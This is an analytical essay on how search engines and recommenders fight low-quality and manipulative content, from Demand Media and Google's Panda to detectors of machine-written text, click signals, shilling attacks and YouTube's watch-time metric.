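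Two people turned the chosen keywords into a headline for 8 cents, according to Computerwoche's *This blog has not been brought to you by an algorithm*, and a freelancer then wrote the article. A former copy editor said writers earned $15 to $30 per article and copy editors $3.50, according to OPLIN, an Ohio library network. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), one contributor compared the job to working at McDonald's and called it "weirdly addictive". In 2009 the company was publishing 4,000 articles and videos a day and expected to reach a million a month by the following summer, according to MediaPost's *Is Media A Slave To Search Algorithms?*

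An article that cost $26 to write and edit would need 2,600 visits to pay for itself if each visit earned one cent. That is a lot for an obscure question, but a guide to removing a stain can get visits for years. Recovering the cost would depend almost entirely on Google continuing to send visitors.

Demand Media sold shares on 25 January 2011, and a day later its share price valued it at $1.9 billion, more than the New York Times Company, according to Bloomberg's *Demand Media's Planet of the Algorithms* (2011). It had not yet made a profit. According to prospectus figures in Low (2011), it lost $22.4 million on revenue of $198.4 million in 2009 and a smaller amount in the first nine months of 2010. Visitors to its sites tended to read one page and leave.

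### Panda and the site-level score

Google launched Panda in the United States a month after the share sale. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said that the update noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. That was nearly four times the share that Penguin affected the following year. eWeek's *Google Panda Search Upgrade Goes International* cited eHow as one of Panda's targets but noted that the site published solid articles as well as poor ones.

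Google kept the signals secret, but its *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) listed 23 questions that Google's engineers asked themselves when writing such algorithms. Some concern the text, such as whether an article has spelling mistakes or says anything beyond the obvious. Others concern the source, such as whether the writer is an expert, whether the site is a recognised authority, and whether a company has outsourced the work to many writers. Another is whether the reader would give the site a credit card number. Software can't answer most of these questions directly, so it has to predict the answers from things it can measure.

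Google holds patents on ways to make such predictions, which Panda may or may not have used. *Might Quality Ratings Influence Web Page Rankings?* discusses one in which a model learns how a website's measurable signals relate to ratings of its quality, and can then score sites that nobody has rated. *A Site Quality Score Estimates A Searcher’s Experience On a Site* describes another, by Navneet Panda and Yun Zhou, that uses phrases. Software records how often each phrase occurs on sites that already have quality scores and works out what score usually goes with each frequency. For a new site, it measures how often the same phrases occur, looks up the corresponding scores, and combines them into a prediction.

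A quality classifier that relies on wording could spot a new content farm on its first day, but it could also give a careful new site a poor score because the writer happens to use the same phrases as farms. Pooling many of the site's pages doesn't remove that error, since the same writer's habits appear in all of them.

Google told site owners that poor content on part of a site could lower the rankings of the whole site. It advised them to improve, merge or delete weak pages, or move them to another domain. A low site score hurts a content farm much more than losing articles one by one, because it reduces traffic to the farm's main asset, its entire archive, at once. The low score also affects new articles on the site, so publishing more does not solve the problem.

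Google supported its choice of targets with data from a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda had not used the data, yet it affected 84% of the several dozen domains that people blocked most. This is fair evidence that Panda found sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how many good sites Panda demoted, because hardly anyone would have blocked those. In April, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm goes global, incorporates user feedback* (2011) announced that blocking data now fed into the rankings, so the data was no longer an independent test. The April changes affected about another 2% of American queries. In August, Singhal (2011) reported that Panda was reaching most other languages and affecting 6% to 9% of queries in them.

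Outside trackers reported a steep fall in eHow's visibility after the April changes, and Demand Media replied that the trackers were overstating its traffic loss. Panda also cost Google money. Matt Cutts, who ran its web spam team at the time, said in 2016 that Google lost enough revenue from partners to disclose it on an earnings call, according to WordDisk's *Google Panda*. That loss suggests the farms' income fell substantially, because Google earned a share of the advertising revenue from partners' pages.

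The big farms did not recover their old position. Yahoo bought Associated Content, a rival of Demand Media, for a reported $90 million in 2010 and closed it in 2014. Demand Media moved into online marketplaces for art and design, renamed itself Leaf Group, and was sold in 2021 for about $323 million. It had spun off its domain business by then, so Panda does not explain the whole fall from $1.9 billion. Panda is one of the more successful defences against low-quality content, judged by its effect on the farms it targeted. It worked on companies that spent about $20 an article, which was enough for a loss of visits to make the articles unprofitable.

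### The Helpful Content system and small publishers

In August 2022, Google returned to site-level scoring with its Helpful Content system. A machine-learning classifier estimated whether a site contained a lot of material written for search engines rather than for people. If the site did, all its pages could rank lower, including the useful ones. The demotion could last for months after the owner removed the poor pages.

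Google retired the separate system in March 2024 and moved its function into core ranking, in the same update that introduced the policy on scaled content abuse. Google said its core systems use many signals and mostly assess individual pages, though some signals still cover whole sites. It later reported that low-quality, unoriginal content in its results had fallen by 45%, but did not publish the measurements behind the figure.

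By then many small publishers were saying Google had mistaken them for content farms. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, complained in February 2024 that famous magazines were outranking it with recommendations for machines they had not tested. It later said it had lost more than 90% of its traffic from Google. Such publishers rarely learn which signal lowered their rankings, and Google tells them only to make better pages. After the 2024 change, they also could not tell which system was responsible.

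Google has answered such complaints in much the same way since Panda. In 2011 it said that any major improvement must push some sites down, and that some owners were blaming Panda for the effects of other changes. Some probably were, since Google had made more than a dozen further adjustments in the ten weeks after Panda's launch. In August 2024 it went further, saying that a new core update took account of creators' feedback and aimed to show more useful pages from small and independent sites, which is close to admitting that earlier updates had missed some of these pages.

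Nobody outside Google can say how many good sites have been wrongly demoted. Complaints are an unreliable measure, because owners whose traffic rises don't write angry posts and owners of poor sites seldom think their sites are poor. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* explains that paid raters use a manual of more than 170 pages to judge whether a planned change improves the results. But if a change replaces one good review with another, the raters may see no harm in it, even if the first reviewer goes out of business. A better test of the complaints would have readers compare the demoted pages with the pages that replaced them, with the domain names hidden.

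### A year of product reviews

The most detailed outside evidence on these updates concerns product reviews. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They saved the top 20 results for each query in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, during which Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranker. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

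The team looked for affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader follows them and buys something. This gives reviewers a reason to recommend products without testing them, although some careful reviewers use affiliate links too.

| Where the pages came from | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% |
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| ChatNoir, same queries | 18% |
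| ChatNoir's whole collection | 2.35% |

The last row makes the search engines look worse than they should, because most web pages have nothing to do with shopping. ChatNoir's 18% is the fairer baseline. Affiliate pages were about 1.6 times as common in Google's results as in ChatNoir's, and 2.3 times as common in Bing's. Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links on average, and more repetitive wording.

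Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of a Google update. The August and September 2022 updates together had the largest effect, removing several spam sites entirely. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages dropped sharply after September and again in February and April, but rose gradually between updates. Review farms, which publish product lists in bulk with a little editorial content, lasted longer than outright spam, and some later returned. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that Google's updates had a "mostly short-lived" effect. Even so, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, so by this measure Google did not get worse. Vocabulary became steadily less varied on all three engines.

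The study can't show whether Google search as a whole got better or worse. Shopping queries attract far more spam than most others, and a year is too short to show a long decline. Nobody asked readers whether the pages helped them, and plain, repetitive wording may be what someone comparing products wants. Data collection also ended six months before the changes of March 2024.

The study by Bevendorff and colleagues lends some support to publishers like HouseFresh. Magazines seemed to be the most common kind of site to enter the 30 most frequent domains for the first time. The researchers took this as a hint that attaching a low-quality review section to a respected title is profitable. A classifier that scores whole sites may help such a section, because the magazine's better pages raise the average. The two researchers who sorted the domains by hand disagreed seven times over whether a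 site was a magazine or a review farm.

Spammers also used a site's good pages. Many of the spam sites had begun as plausible review sites and then switched to mass-produced pages filled with Amazon search results. Others were quite likely old domains that somebody had bought or hijacked. Most were defunct by the end of the year, but they had ranked well before then.

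## Quality classifiers against machine-written text

The classifiers that researchers built in the 2000s caught spam because text that was cheap to produce repeated itself, reused other people's sentences or strung words together at random. A language model can now write a thousand pages about air purifiers in well-formed sentences that appear nowhere else on the web. Researchers can still train classifiers to estimate whether a machine wrote a page, whether the page is any good, or whether its publisher made it to manipulate rankings. People tend to treat these as one question, especially when they complain about "AI slop", but the answers often differ.

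### Authorship, quality and intent

Knowing that a machine wrote or edited a page isn't enough to classify it as spam. If a plumber publishes an accurate page about boilers that a chatbot has tidied up, few people would call it spam. Human freelancers wrote Demand Media's thin articles. A marketer can also order 1,800 competent articles purely to take a rival's visitors, even though a reader might find any one of them useful.

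*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) notes that people consider some human writing slop, and that they don't consider all machine writing slop. It also found that capable reasoning models failed to identify slop reliably, though newer models may do better.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether factual errors became more common as machine text spread. It found no significant link, but with only 33 monthly samples it could have missed a modest effect. The average similarity score was 33% higher among machine-written pages than among other pages. A tenth page making the same points is of little use, so a ranker has reason to show fewer such pages, but not to treat each one as spam.

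Intent is the hardest of the three to judge from a page because it is a fact about the publisher. The evidence is usually how many pages the publisher put out, how fast, and on what subjects.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Most of the recent estimates use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that saves a large sample of public web pages about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5.1 million pages from 71 of its crawls, sampling heavily linked and obscure domains separately to get enough of each. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) uses 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole sites from 15 pages each and counts only those whose prose is mostly machine-written. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles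 as Humans* (2026) covers 55,400 English articles. Dolezal and colleagues instead sampled newly archived pages from the Internet Archive.

| Study | What it counted | Share machine-written or machine-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
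| Pew Research Center | Pages in the same crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| He and Govindan | Sites archived January to July 2026 | 21% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. Graphite counts only new articles, and the machine-written share of those has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues count all pages online, old and new, and the share they measure has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Both can be right, because the overall share can rise as new pages accumulate, even if the mix of new pages stays the same. Pew's 35% is less reliable than it looks, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages aren't a random sample.

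The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams used Pangram's free detector. Pew reported the uncorrected share of pages flagged, at a setting that flagged about 1% of pages from 2021. Visokay and colleagues used a setting that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake, so their setting was probably looser and caught more. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and used a statistical model to remove false alarms and add back missed machine text. Pew's figure is likely too low, and the accuracy of theirs depends on how well the model estimates detector error.

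Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. They also sorted domains by PageRank and found machine text on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked group. A ranker that favours well-linked domains would therefore show a smaller share of machine text than the web contains, even without analysing the text. A penalty for machine authorship would fall mostly on small sites, many of them run by people who don't enjoy writing.

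### How much of it ranks

For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* (2025), the agency Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Its detector classified 14% of all the articles, and 7% of those ranked first, as machine-written. Graphite sells help with search traffic, so it has a stake in which kinds of content clients think work.

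The agency put the detector's false-positive rate at 4.2%, which is large next to a result of 7%. If a detector flags a share f of articles, catches a share R of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share F of the human ones, the true share is

**(f − F) / (R − F)**

The detector flagged 14% of high-ranking articles as machine-written. Correcting for its 4.2% false positive rate and 99.4% detection rate puts the true share at about 10%. Among articles ranked first, the corrected share is about 3%. The correction assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes on high-ranking articles as on the test articles, which nobody has checked.

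He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 43.8% of the searches returned at least one such site in the top ten. These sites ranked barely lower than the others, with a median position of 12 against 11. On Google, Graphite found that when the same search returned both human-written and machine-written articles, the human-written ones tended to rank higher. Machine-written pages are concentrated on domains with few links, which alone could push them down, so this difference doesn't show that Google recognises machine text.

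AI answer engines cite machine-written pages at similar rates. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector flagged about 16% of the sources they cited as machine-written.

Of the 2,470 machine-dominated sites that He and Govindan found on Bing, 1,669 had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had been parked or abandoned and were later revived. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Others had been working sites that switched to machine text and then published much faster.

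### How authorship detectors work and fail

There are two main kinds of detector. Trained detectors such as Pangram's learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing, much as the older spam classifiers learnt from labelled pages. Zero-shot detectors need no labelled examples. They measure how predictable a text is, usually by its perplexity, which for a text of n words is

**exp(−(1/n) × [sum of log p(w) over every word w])**

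where p(w) is the probability that a language model assigns to each word given the words before it. Models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. Binoculars, a widely used zero-shot detector, divides a text's perplexity by a baseline calculated from the predictions of two models, which corrects for subjects that are unpredictable whoever writes about them.

The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on unedited text. Graphite tested three of them on articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and each missed less than 2% on average. They wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT's release. Those rates may overstate the detectors' errors, because Graphite used recent copies of the articles and a few may have been rewritten since. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages that Common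 Crawl had saved before 2022, and it flagged two.

General-purpose models have caught up too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a document's prose and who supplied its ideas. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of documents in 2024, and the best current models get both right for 91%, with almost no false accusations.

Free detectors have fared worse as language models have improved. In 2025 Binoculars helped He and Govindan identify nearly all the test sites they had made with the website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the same method identified none of 67 new sites. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a follow-up test, but the test cost around $100, or more than seven cents a page, while generating a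 thousand words of raw text costs about three cents. A search company could run its own detector for much less, but would have to keep retraining it.

Rewriting weakens detectors more than new models do. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test in which two zero-shot detectors, set to flag 1% of human text by mistake, caught 91% to 94% of text straight from a model but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Spammers can also buy "humanizers", tools that reword machine text to get it past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested one on 2,568 texts. It lowered the average score from the detector Pangram to 0.03 or 0.04, on a scale where 1 means fully machine-written. For the texts from 2023 to 2025, the correlation between Pangram's scores and those of its rival GPTZero dropped from 0.74 to 0.19.

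One approach is to classify text by its structure instead of its wording. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 posts that five models wrote from the same briefs. Madler, who works at the company Sitefire, had a language model answer 176 questions about each post's structure, such as what evidence it offers and in what order it makes its points. A classifier trained on the answers scored 97.0 out of 100 on posts from companies it had not seen. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over human and machine posts. When each model reworded its own posts, the score fell only to 96.1.

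This is a real improvement, but the rewording didn't change the structure, and a spammer who knew the questions could ask a model for a less tidy one. Scoring one post also took 11 calls to a language model, which is a lot of computation for a page that may never get a visitor.

It isn't clear how a detector should label text that people and machines write together. Visokay and colleagues tried two detectors on 258 such texts from *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), in which models had typically produced about three-quarters of the words. Pangram's free detector flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%. OpAI-Bench (2026) put documents through successive rounds of machine editing and found that the half-changed versions were often harder to detect than either the originals or the heavily edited ones. He and Govindan chose not to count sites whose owners had merely polished their text with a model.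 A search engine would probably want to do the same, but then a spammer could escape by "polishing" somebody else's human-written page.

### What happens to precision and volume

A detector's error rates don't show how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how common spam is. Let s be the share of pages that are spam, R the share of spam that the classifier catches (its recall) and F the share of honest pages that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged pages that really are spam, its precision, is

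**sR / [sR + (1 − s)F]**

In a set of 10,000 pages, of which 1,000 are spam, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 spam pages and 90 honest ones, so its precision is 900/990, or about 91%. If spammers then reword their text and recall drops to 30%, the classifier flags 300 spam pages and the same 90 honest ones, and precision falls to 300/390, or about 77%. An engine that considers a wrongful demotion nine times as harmful as a missed spam page needs to be more than 90% sure that a page is spam before demoting it, so it could act on the flags in the first case but not in the second. Acting on them in the second case would harm honest publishers no more than before, but it would demote much less spam.

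The 1% false-positive rate may also be optimistic. Visokay and colleagues set their free detectors to that rate on test documents, but Pangram's free detector then flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. At 4.5%, precision would be 69% with the higher recall and 43% with the lower. The mistakes also clustered on particular domains, apparently because the detector reacted to site templates, so some site owners would have most of their pages flagged.

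Even if a classifier's recall stays at 90%, the number of spam pages it misses rises in proportion to the number that spammers publish.

| Spam pages published | Spam pages missed | Spam as a share of the pages left | Recall needed to miss only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 53% | 99.9% |

The third column assumes that the 9,000 honest pages stay the same and that the classifier removes 90 of them. Precision improves as spam grows, reaching 99.9% in the last row, so an engineer who watched only precision would think things were going well.

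Only a few pages can rank at the top, so a larger share of the index doesn't translate directly into a larger share of the results. If the missed pages are on domains with no reputation, most will rank too low for anyone to see. The damage is likely to be worst for obscure questions that few legitimate pages answer.

Assuming constant recall is also a simplification. A spammer can write several versions of a page and keep whichever one passes the classifier. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 versions would give a 90% chance that at least one did, for well under a dollar. But mass production also gives the defender more evidence, provided the pages can be traced to one source. When He and Govindan used only one page per site, their classifier missed at most 15.2% of machine-written sites in nine out of ten trials. With 15 pages per site, that figure fell to 1.5%.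 Spammers can avoid this by spreading their pages over many domains, but they have to pay for each domain.

### Do neural retrievers favour machine text?

A search system may move machine-written text up before its ranker can demote it. Many search systems use a neural retriever, which converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the query's. In 2023 Dai and colleagues reported that these retrievers tended to rank passages rewritten by a language model above the human originals, even though both had the same meaning. They named this "source bias".

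Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result and then looked for its cause. All the retrievers in their replication had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant, so they tested retrievers before and after that training. On questions about scientific claims, the retriever Contriever put a correct human passage first for 27.7% of queries and a correct machine rewrite first for 22.7% before the training. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers initially favoured human text on one set of questions and machine text on another, but after the training all of them leaned towards machine text.

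Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found much the same on a larger scale in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels each favored machine text on all 14 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 combinations. Eight retrievers with other kinds of training gave mixed results.

Researchers agree less about why retrievers prefer machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argued that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity. Huang and colleagues found that the passages people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest and used slightly more specific words. Machine text shares these traits, which a retriever could learn in training as a shortcut to relevance. But across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's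 score was never stronger than −0.033, so perplexity can explain only a little of the preference. Xion and Nejdl also found that a measure of perplexity taken from the retrievers themselves predicted relevance hardly better than chance. The training explanation is better supported, and it implies that engineers can reduce the bias. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing training examples more carefully, and separately by removing part of the numerical representation.

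These experiments don't show that machine text has an advantage on Google or Bing. They used small research retrievers and compared rewrites with their own originals, whereas commercial engines also use links, clicks and site quality. On Bing, sites with mostly machine-written text did slightly worse than others in 2025. The bias could matter more in systems that rely mainly on a neural retriever. It may also grow if engineers train retrievers on machine text, which made retrievers strongly favor such text in Xion and Nejdl's tests.

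### Google's policy on scaled content abuse

*Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google replaced its ban on "automatically generated content". In April 2022, Google narrowed the ban to material meant to manipulate rankings, though John Mueller still said that month that machine-learning output broke the guidelines. In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google said appropriate use of AI was acceptable. In March 2024, it stopped considering authorship and based its policy on the publisher's purpose, the scale of the output and its value to users.

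Google's examples of abuse include scraped pages that a publisher translates or fills with synonyms, and groups of sites set up to hide how much their owner is producing. Google has never said how many pages are too many. Software called SpamBrain does most of the detection, and staff can also impose penalties by hand. Google's paid raters are supposed to give the lowest rating to a site full of mass-produced, worthless pages, even if they can't tell how the owner made them.

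In principle, the policy makes humanizers useless as a defence, because rewording a page doesn't change why someone published it. The policy also doesn't penalize the plumber. But software can't observe purpose directly and has to infer it from other evidence.

A case from before the policy shows what that evidence can look like. In November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described exporting the list of pages on Exceljet, a spreadsheet tutorial site, and using AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a start-up called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits and called it an "SEO heist". By mid-December Causal was getting 190,000 visits, down from about 610,000 at the start of October, according to figures Rijo cites. A reader of one article would have had no reason to suspect the scheme, but the copied list of topics revealed it, and Ward had publicly boasted about it.

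He and Govindan found similar evidence without a confession. Eighteen sites in their sample sent their advertising income to the same account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. Another 32 sites ran identical software and carried no advertising, but all linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links. A classifier that used only the text would have missed these signs of intent, which came from the sites' ownership and links.

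Honest publishers can produce some of the same signs. A weather service, for example, may have a templated page for every town in a country. Without a published limit, its owner can't know whether Google will treat those pages as a useful catalogue or an attempt to game the rankings.

### The 2026 spam updates

Google released spam updates in March, June, August and September 2026. As usual, it gave no figures for their effect, so most of the public detail comes from consultants. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) describes four unnamed sites that lost visibility. One had combined templated pages with AI-generated ones in a field where bad advice can damage people's health or finances. Gabe reports that sites hit by the update could also drop out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that recovery is possible but usually takes months.

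Gabe sells recovery services to such sites, so stories of dramatic losses and possible recovery help advertise his business. Some of the owners came to him because their traffic had collapsed, and there is no comparison sample of sites that did the same things and kept their rankings. The cases make it plausible that the update affected mass-produced pages, but they can't show what share of those pages it affected.

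Some SEO practitioners think Google is losing to spam. Harry Clarkson-Bennett runs SEO at the Telegraph, which competes with spam sites for readers. At the end of 2025, he argued in Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse* that Google was spending too little on ordinary search while it chased AI products. He also wrote that more than half of the content on the internet was AI slop, which goes well beyond the evidence, because the figures near 50% cover only new articles and measure authorship, not quality. He made a stronger point about expired domains, which he said were reaching the top of Google's results more often than at any time he could remember. One example was the former website of London Road Safety, which a buyer had turned into a single page listing betting sites.

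## Clicks, watch time and ratings in recommendation systems

A ranker can also score an item by what people do with it. If most visitors to a page about boilers return to the search results within seconds, the page probably didn't help them, however well it reads. The page's owner can't fake those reactions by editing the text, but anyone can buy fake ones, so a system that learns from behaviour needs a way to determine whose behaviour to count.

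### From clicks to a ranking signal

Whenever a search engine or feed shows someone a list, software logs the items, their order and what the person did next. According to the court's description, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google's data includes which link a person clicks, how long they hover over it, and whether and how quickly they click back.

Raw click counts mostly reflect where an item appeared. In 2005 Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked the eyes of students using Google and showed some of them the top two results in reverse order. The students still tended to click whichever came first. To correct for this, engineers estimate e(k), the chance that a person looks at position k at all, and divide by it:

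**appeal = (clicks / times shown) / e(k)**

Suppose that everyone looks at position 1 but only 30% of people look at position 5. A page in first place that gets 300 clicks from 1,000 showings has an appeal of 0.30. A page in fifth place that gets 120 clicks from 1,000 showings was seen by only 300 people, so its appeal is 0.40 and it should move up. Engineers can estimate e(k), the share of people who look at position k, by randomly swapping results for a small share of users and measuring how the clicks change.

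The correction also helps spammers, whose pages usually start low on the list. In this example, a click in fifth place counts as much as 3.3 clicks in first place, even if the click is fake. Engineers can cap the weight of any one click, but then they under-correct for honest pages.

The next step is to add up the records for each pairing of a query and a page. Google does this with a system called Navboost, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the American antitrust case. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) quotes Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, as saying, "Navboost is not a machine-learning system. It's just a big table." The table lists how many clicks each page received for each query. It covers 13 months of data, which the court compared to more than 17 years of Bing's.

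Navboost is one of many signals. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, listed it among the key ones in testimony reported by Search Engine Land. He said signals such as PageRank and location together produce a score that Google uses to cut tens of thousands of pages to a few hundred. Slower models then re-rank a few dozen of those. Notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describe the top-level signals as aggregates of "raw" ones. According to another Justice Department exhibit, engineers build nearly all the signals by hand. They typically fit a formula to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels, so they can see why a signal went wrong and adjust it.

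Click data is much easier to distort for rare queries than for common ones. Over 13 months, 500 fake clicks would add about 0.1% to the total for a query that gets 400,000 real clicks, but would outnumber the real clicks by more than 12 to 1 for a query that gets 40. In 2014 the SEO consultant Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for "imec lab" and click on his blog post, which rose from seventh place to first within hours. This was a single uncontrolled trial on a query that hardly anyone types, so it doesn't show that the same trick would work for a common query like "car insurance".

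### How fake profiles raise a rating

A film service often has no query to go on. Collaborative filtering predicts what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. To predict what Ana would give film X, one simple version averages the ratings of people whose past ratings resemble hers, and gives closer matches more weight:

**predicted rating = [sum of s(v) × r(v) over all similar users v] / [sum of s(v)]**

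where s(v) is the correlation between v's ratings and Ana's, and r(v) is v's rating of film X.

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film X | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −1.00 |
| Each fake account | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |

Dev's tastes are the opposite of Ana's, so the system leaves him out. Before the attack, Ana's predicted rating for film X is (1.00 × 2 + 0.84 × 1) / 1.84, or about 1.5 stars, so the system will never recommend it to her. The film's distributor then registers three fake accounts and uses them to rate films A, B and C as Ana does and to give film X five stars. The prediction rises to 17.84 / 4.84, or about 3.7 stars. This is a shilling attack, a false-identity attack that uses fake profiles to promote or bury an item.

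A real attacker can't see Ana's ratings, but average ratings are usually public, and a fake profile that gives every well-known film roughly its average score will resemble many people's profiles. Having many real ratings for a film protects Ana better than keeping her own ratings private. If 5,000 people with Ana's tastes had rated film X at an average of 1.5, three fake accounts would leave the prediction at 1.5.

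Shyong Lam and John Riedl tested such attacks in 2004 on ratings from MovieLens, their research group's film-recommendation site. Fake profiles built from each film's average rating did more damage than those with ratings scattered around the overall average. Films with few ratings were easier to push. The attacks worked much better on systems that compare users, like the one above, than on systems that compare films by whether the same people rate them alike. The standard measure of accuracy, the average error over all predictions, hardly changed, so an operator who relied on it would have missed the attack.

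Fake profiles of that period were easy to find because they followed a template. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) replaced the template with language-model agents, which chose items, rated them and wrote matching reviews. The agents also mentioned the target's features in reviews of unrelated products, so that a recommender that learns from text would associate those products with the target. They worked without access to the recommender's internal data, and were more effective and harder to detect than earlier attacks with the same limitation. However, these tests used stored datasets, where adding an account is free and requires no bank card or phone number check.

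Amazon sellers have often found it simpler to hire real people to write reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, typically by refunding the purchase after a five-star review. The reviewers bought the products from ordinary accounts, so the purchase records were genuine even though the opinions were paid for. Ratings rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that the scheme mostly promoted poor products. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but usually months later, after the sellers had already made the sales.

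### Watch time, clickbait and angry comments

When people game a measure of behaviour, a platform can look for fake activity or switch to another measure. In 2012 YouTube switched its recommendations from clicks to watch time, because favouring clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Views immediately dropped by 20%, according to Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice president of engineering.

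Google engineers described one way to predict watch time in 2016. They trained a model to distinguish showings that led to a click from showings that didn't, and weighted each click by how long the person watched. For a video with N showings and k clicks, the odds that such a model learns are

**(total seconds watched) / (N − k)**

When clicks are rare, this score is close to the expected watch time per showing. Suppose a misleading video gets 100 clicks from 1,000 showings and people leave after ten seconds. Its score is 1,000 seconds of watch time divided by the 900 showings without a click, or 1.1. An honest video with the same number of showings and 40 clicks of 200 seconds each scores 8,000 / 960, or 8.3, despite getting fewer than half as many clicks.

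Uploaders now had a reason to make videos longer. Advertising rules gave them another, because until July 2020 a video had to last ten minutes to carry advertisements in the middle. Videos dragged out to just past ten minutes became common and annoyed viewers, though it is hard to say which incentive contributed more. YouTube later began asking samples of viewers to rate videos out of five, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gave four or five stars. A model predicts how other viewers would answer. Surveys are harder to rig than watch time because YouTube chooses whom to ask, so a spammer who controls 1% of accounts can expect to receive only about 1% of the surveys.

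Facebook made a longer series of changes. In August 2014 it began to demote links that people clicked and then quickly abandoned. Two years later it added a classifier trained on tens of thousands of headlines to recognise the wording of clickbait. It also used the results to demote links from websites and Facebook pages that consistently posted clickbait, so a source's reputation depended on how the classifier had rated its headlines. In December 2017 it started demoting posts that begged for likes and comments.

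Facebook made its largest change in January 2018, when it announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations. According to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reporting on internal documents, a like earned a post one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment 30. Publishers and politicians noticed that people comment on things that make them angry. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

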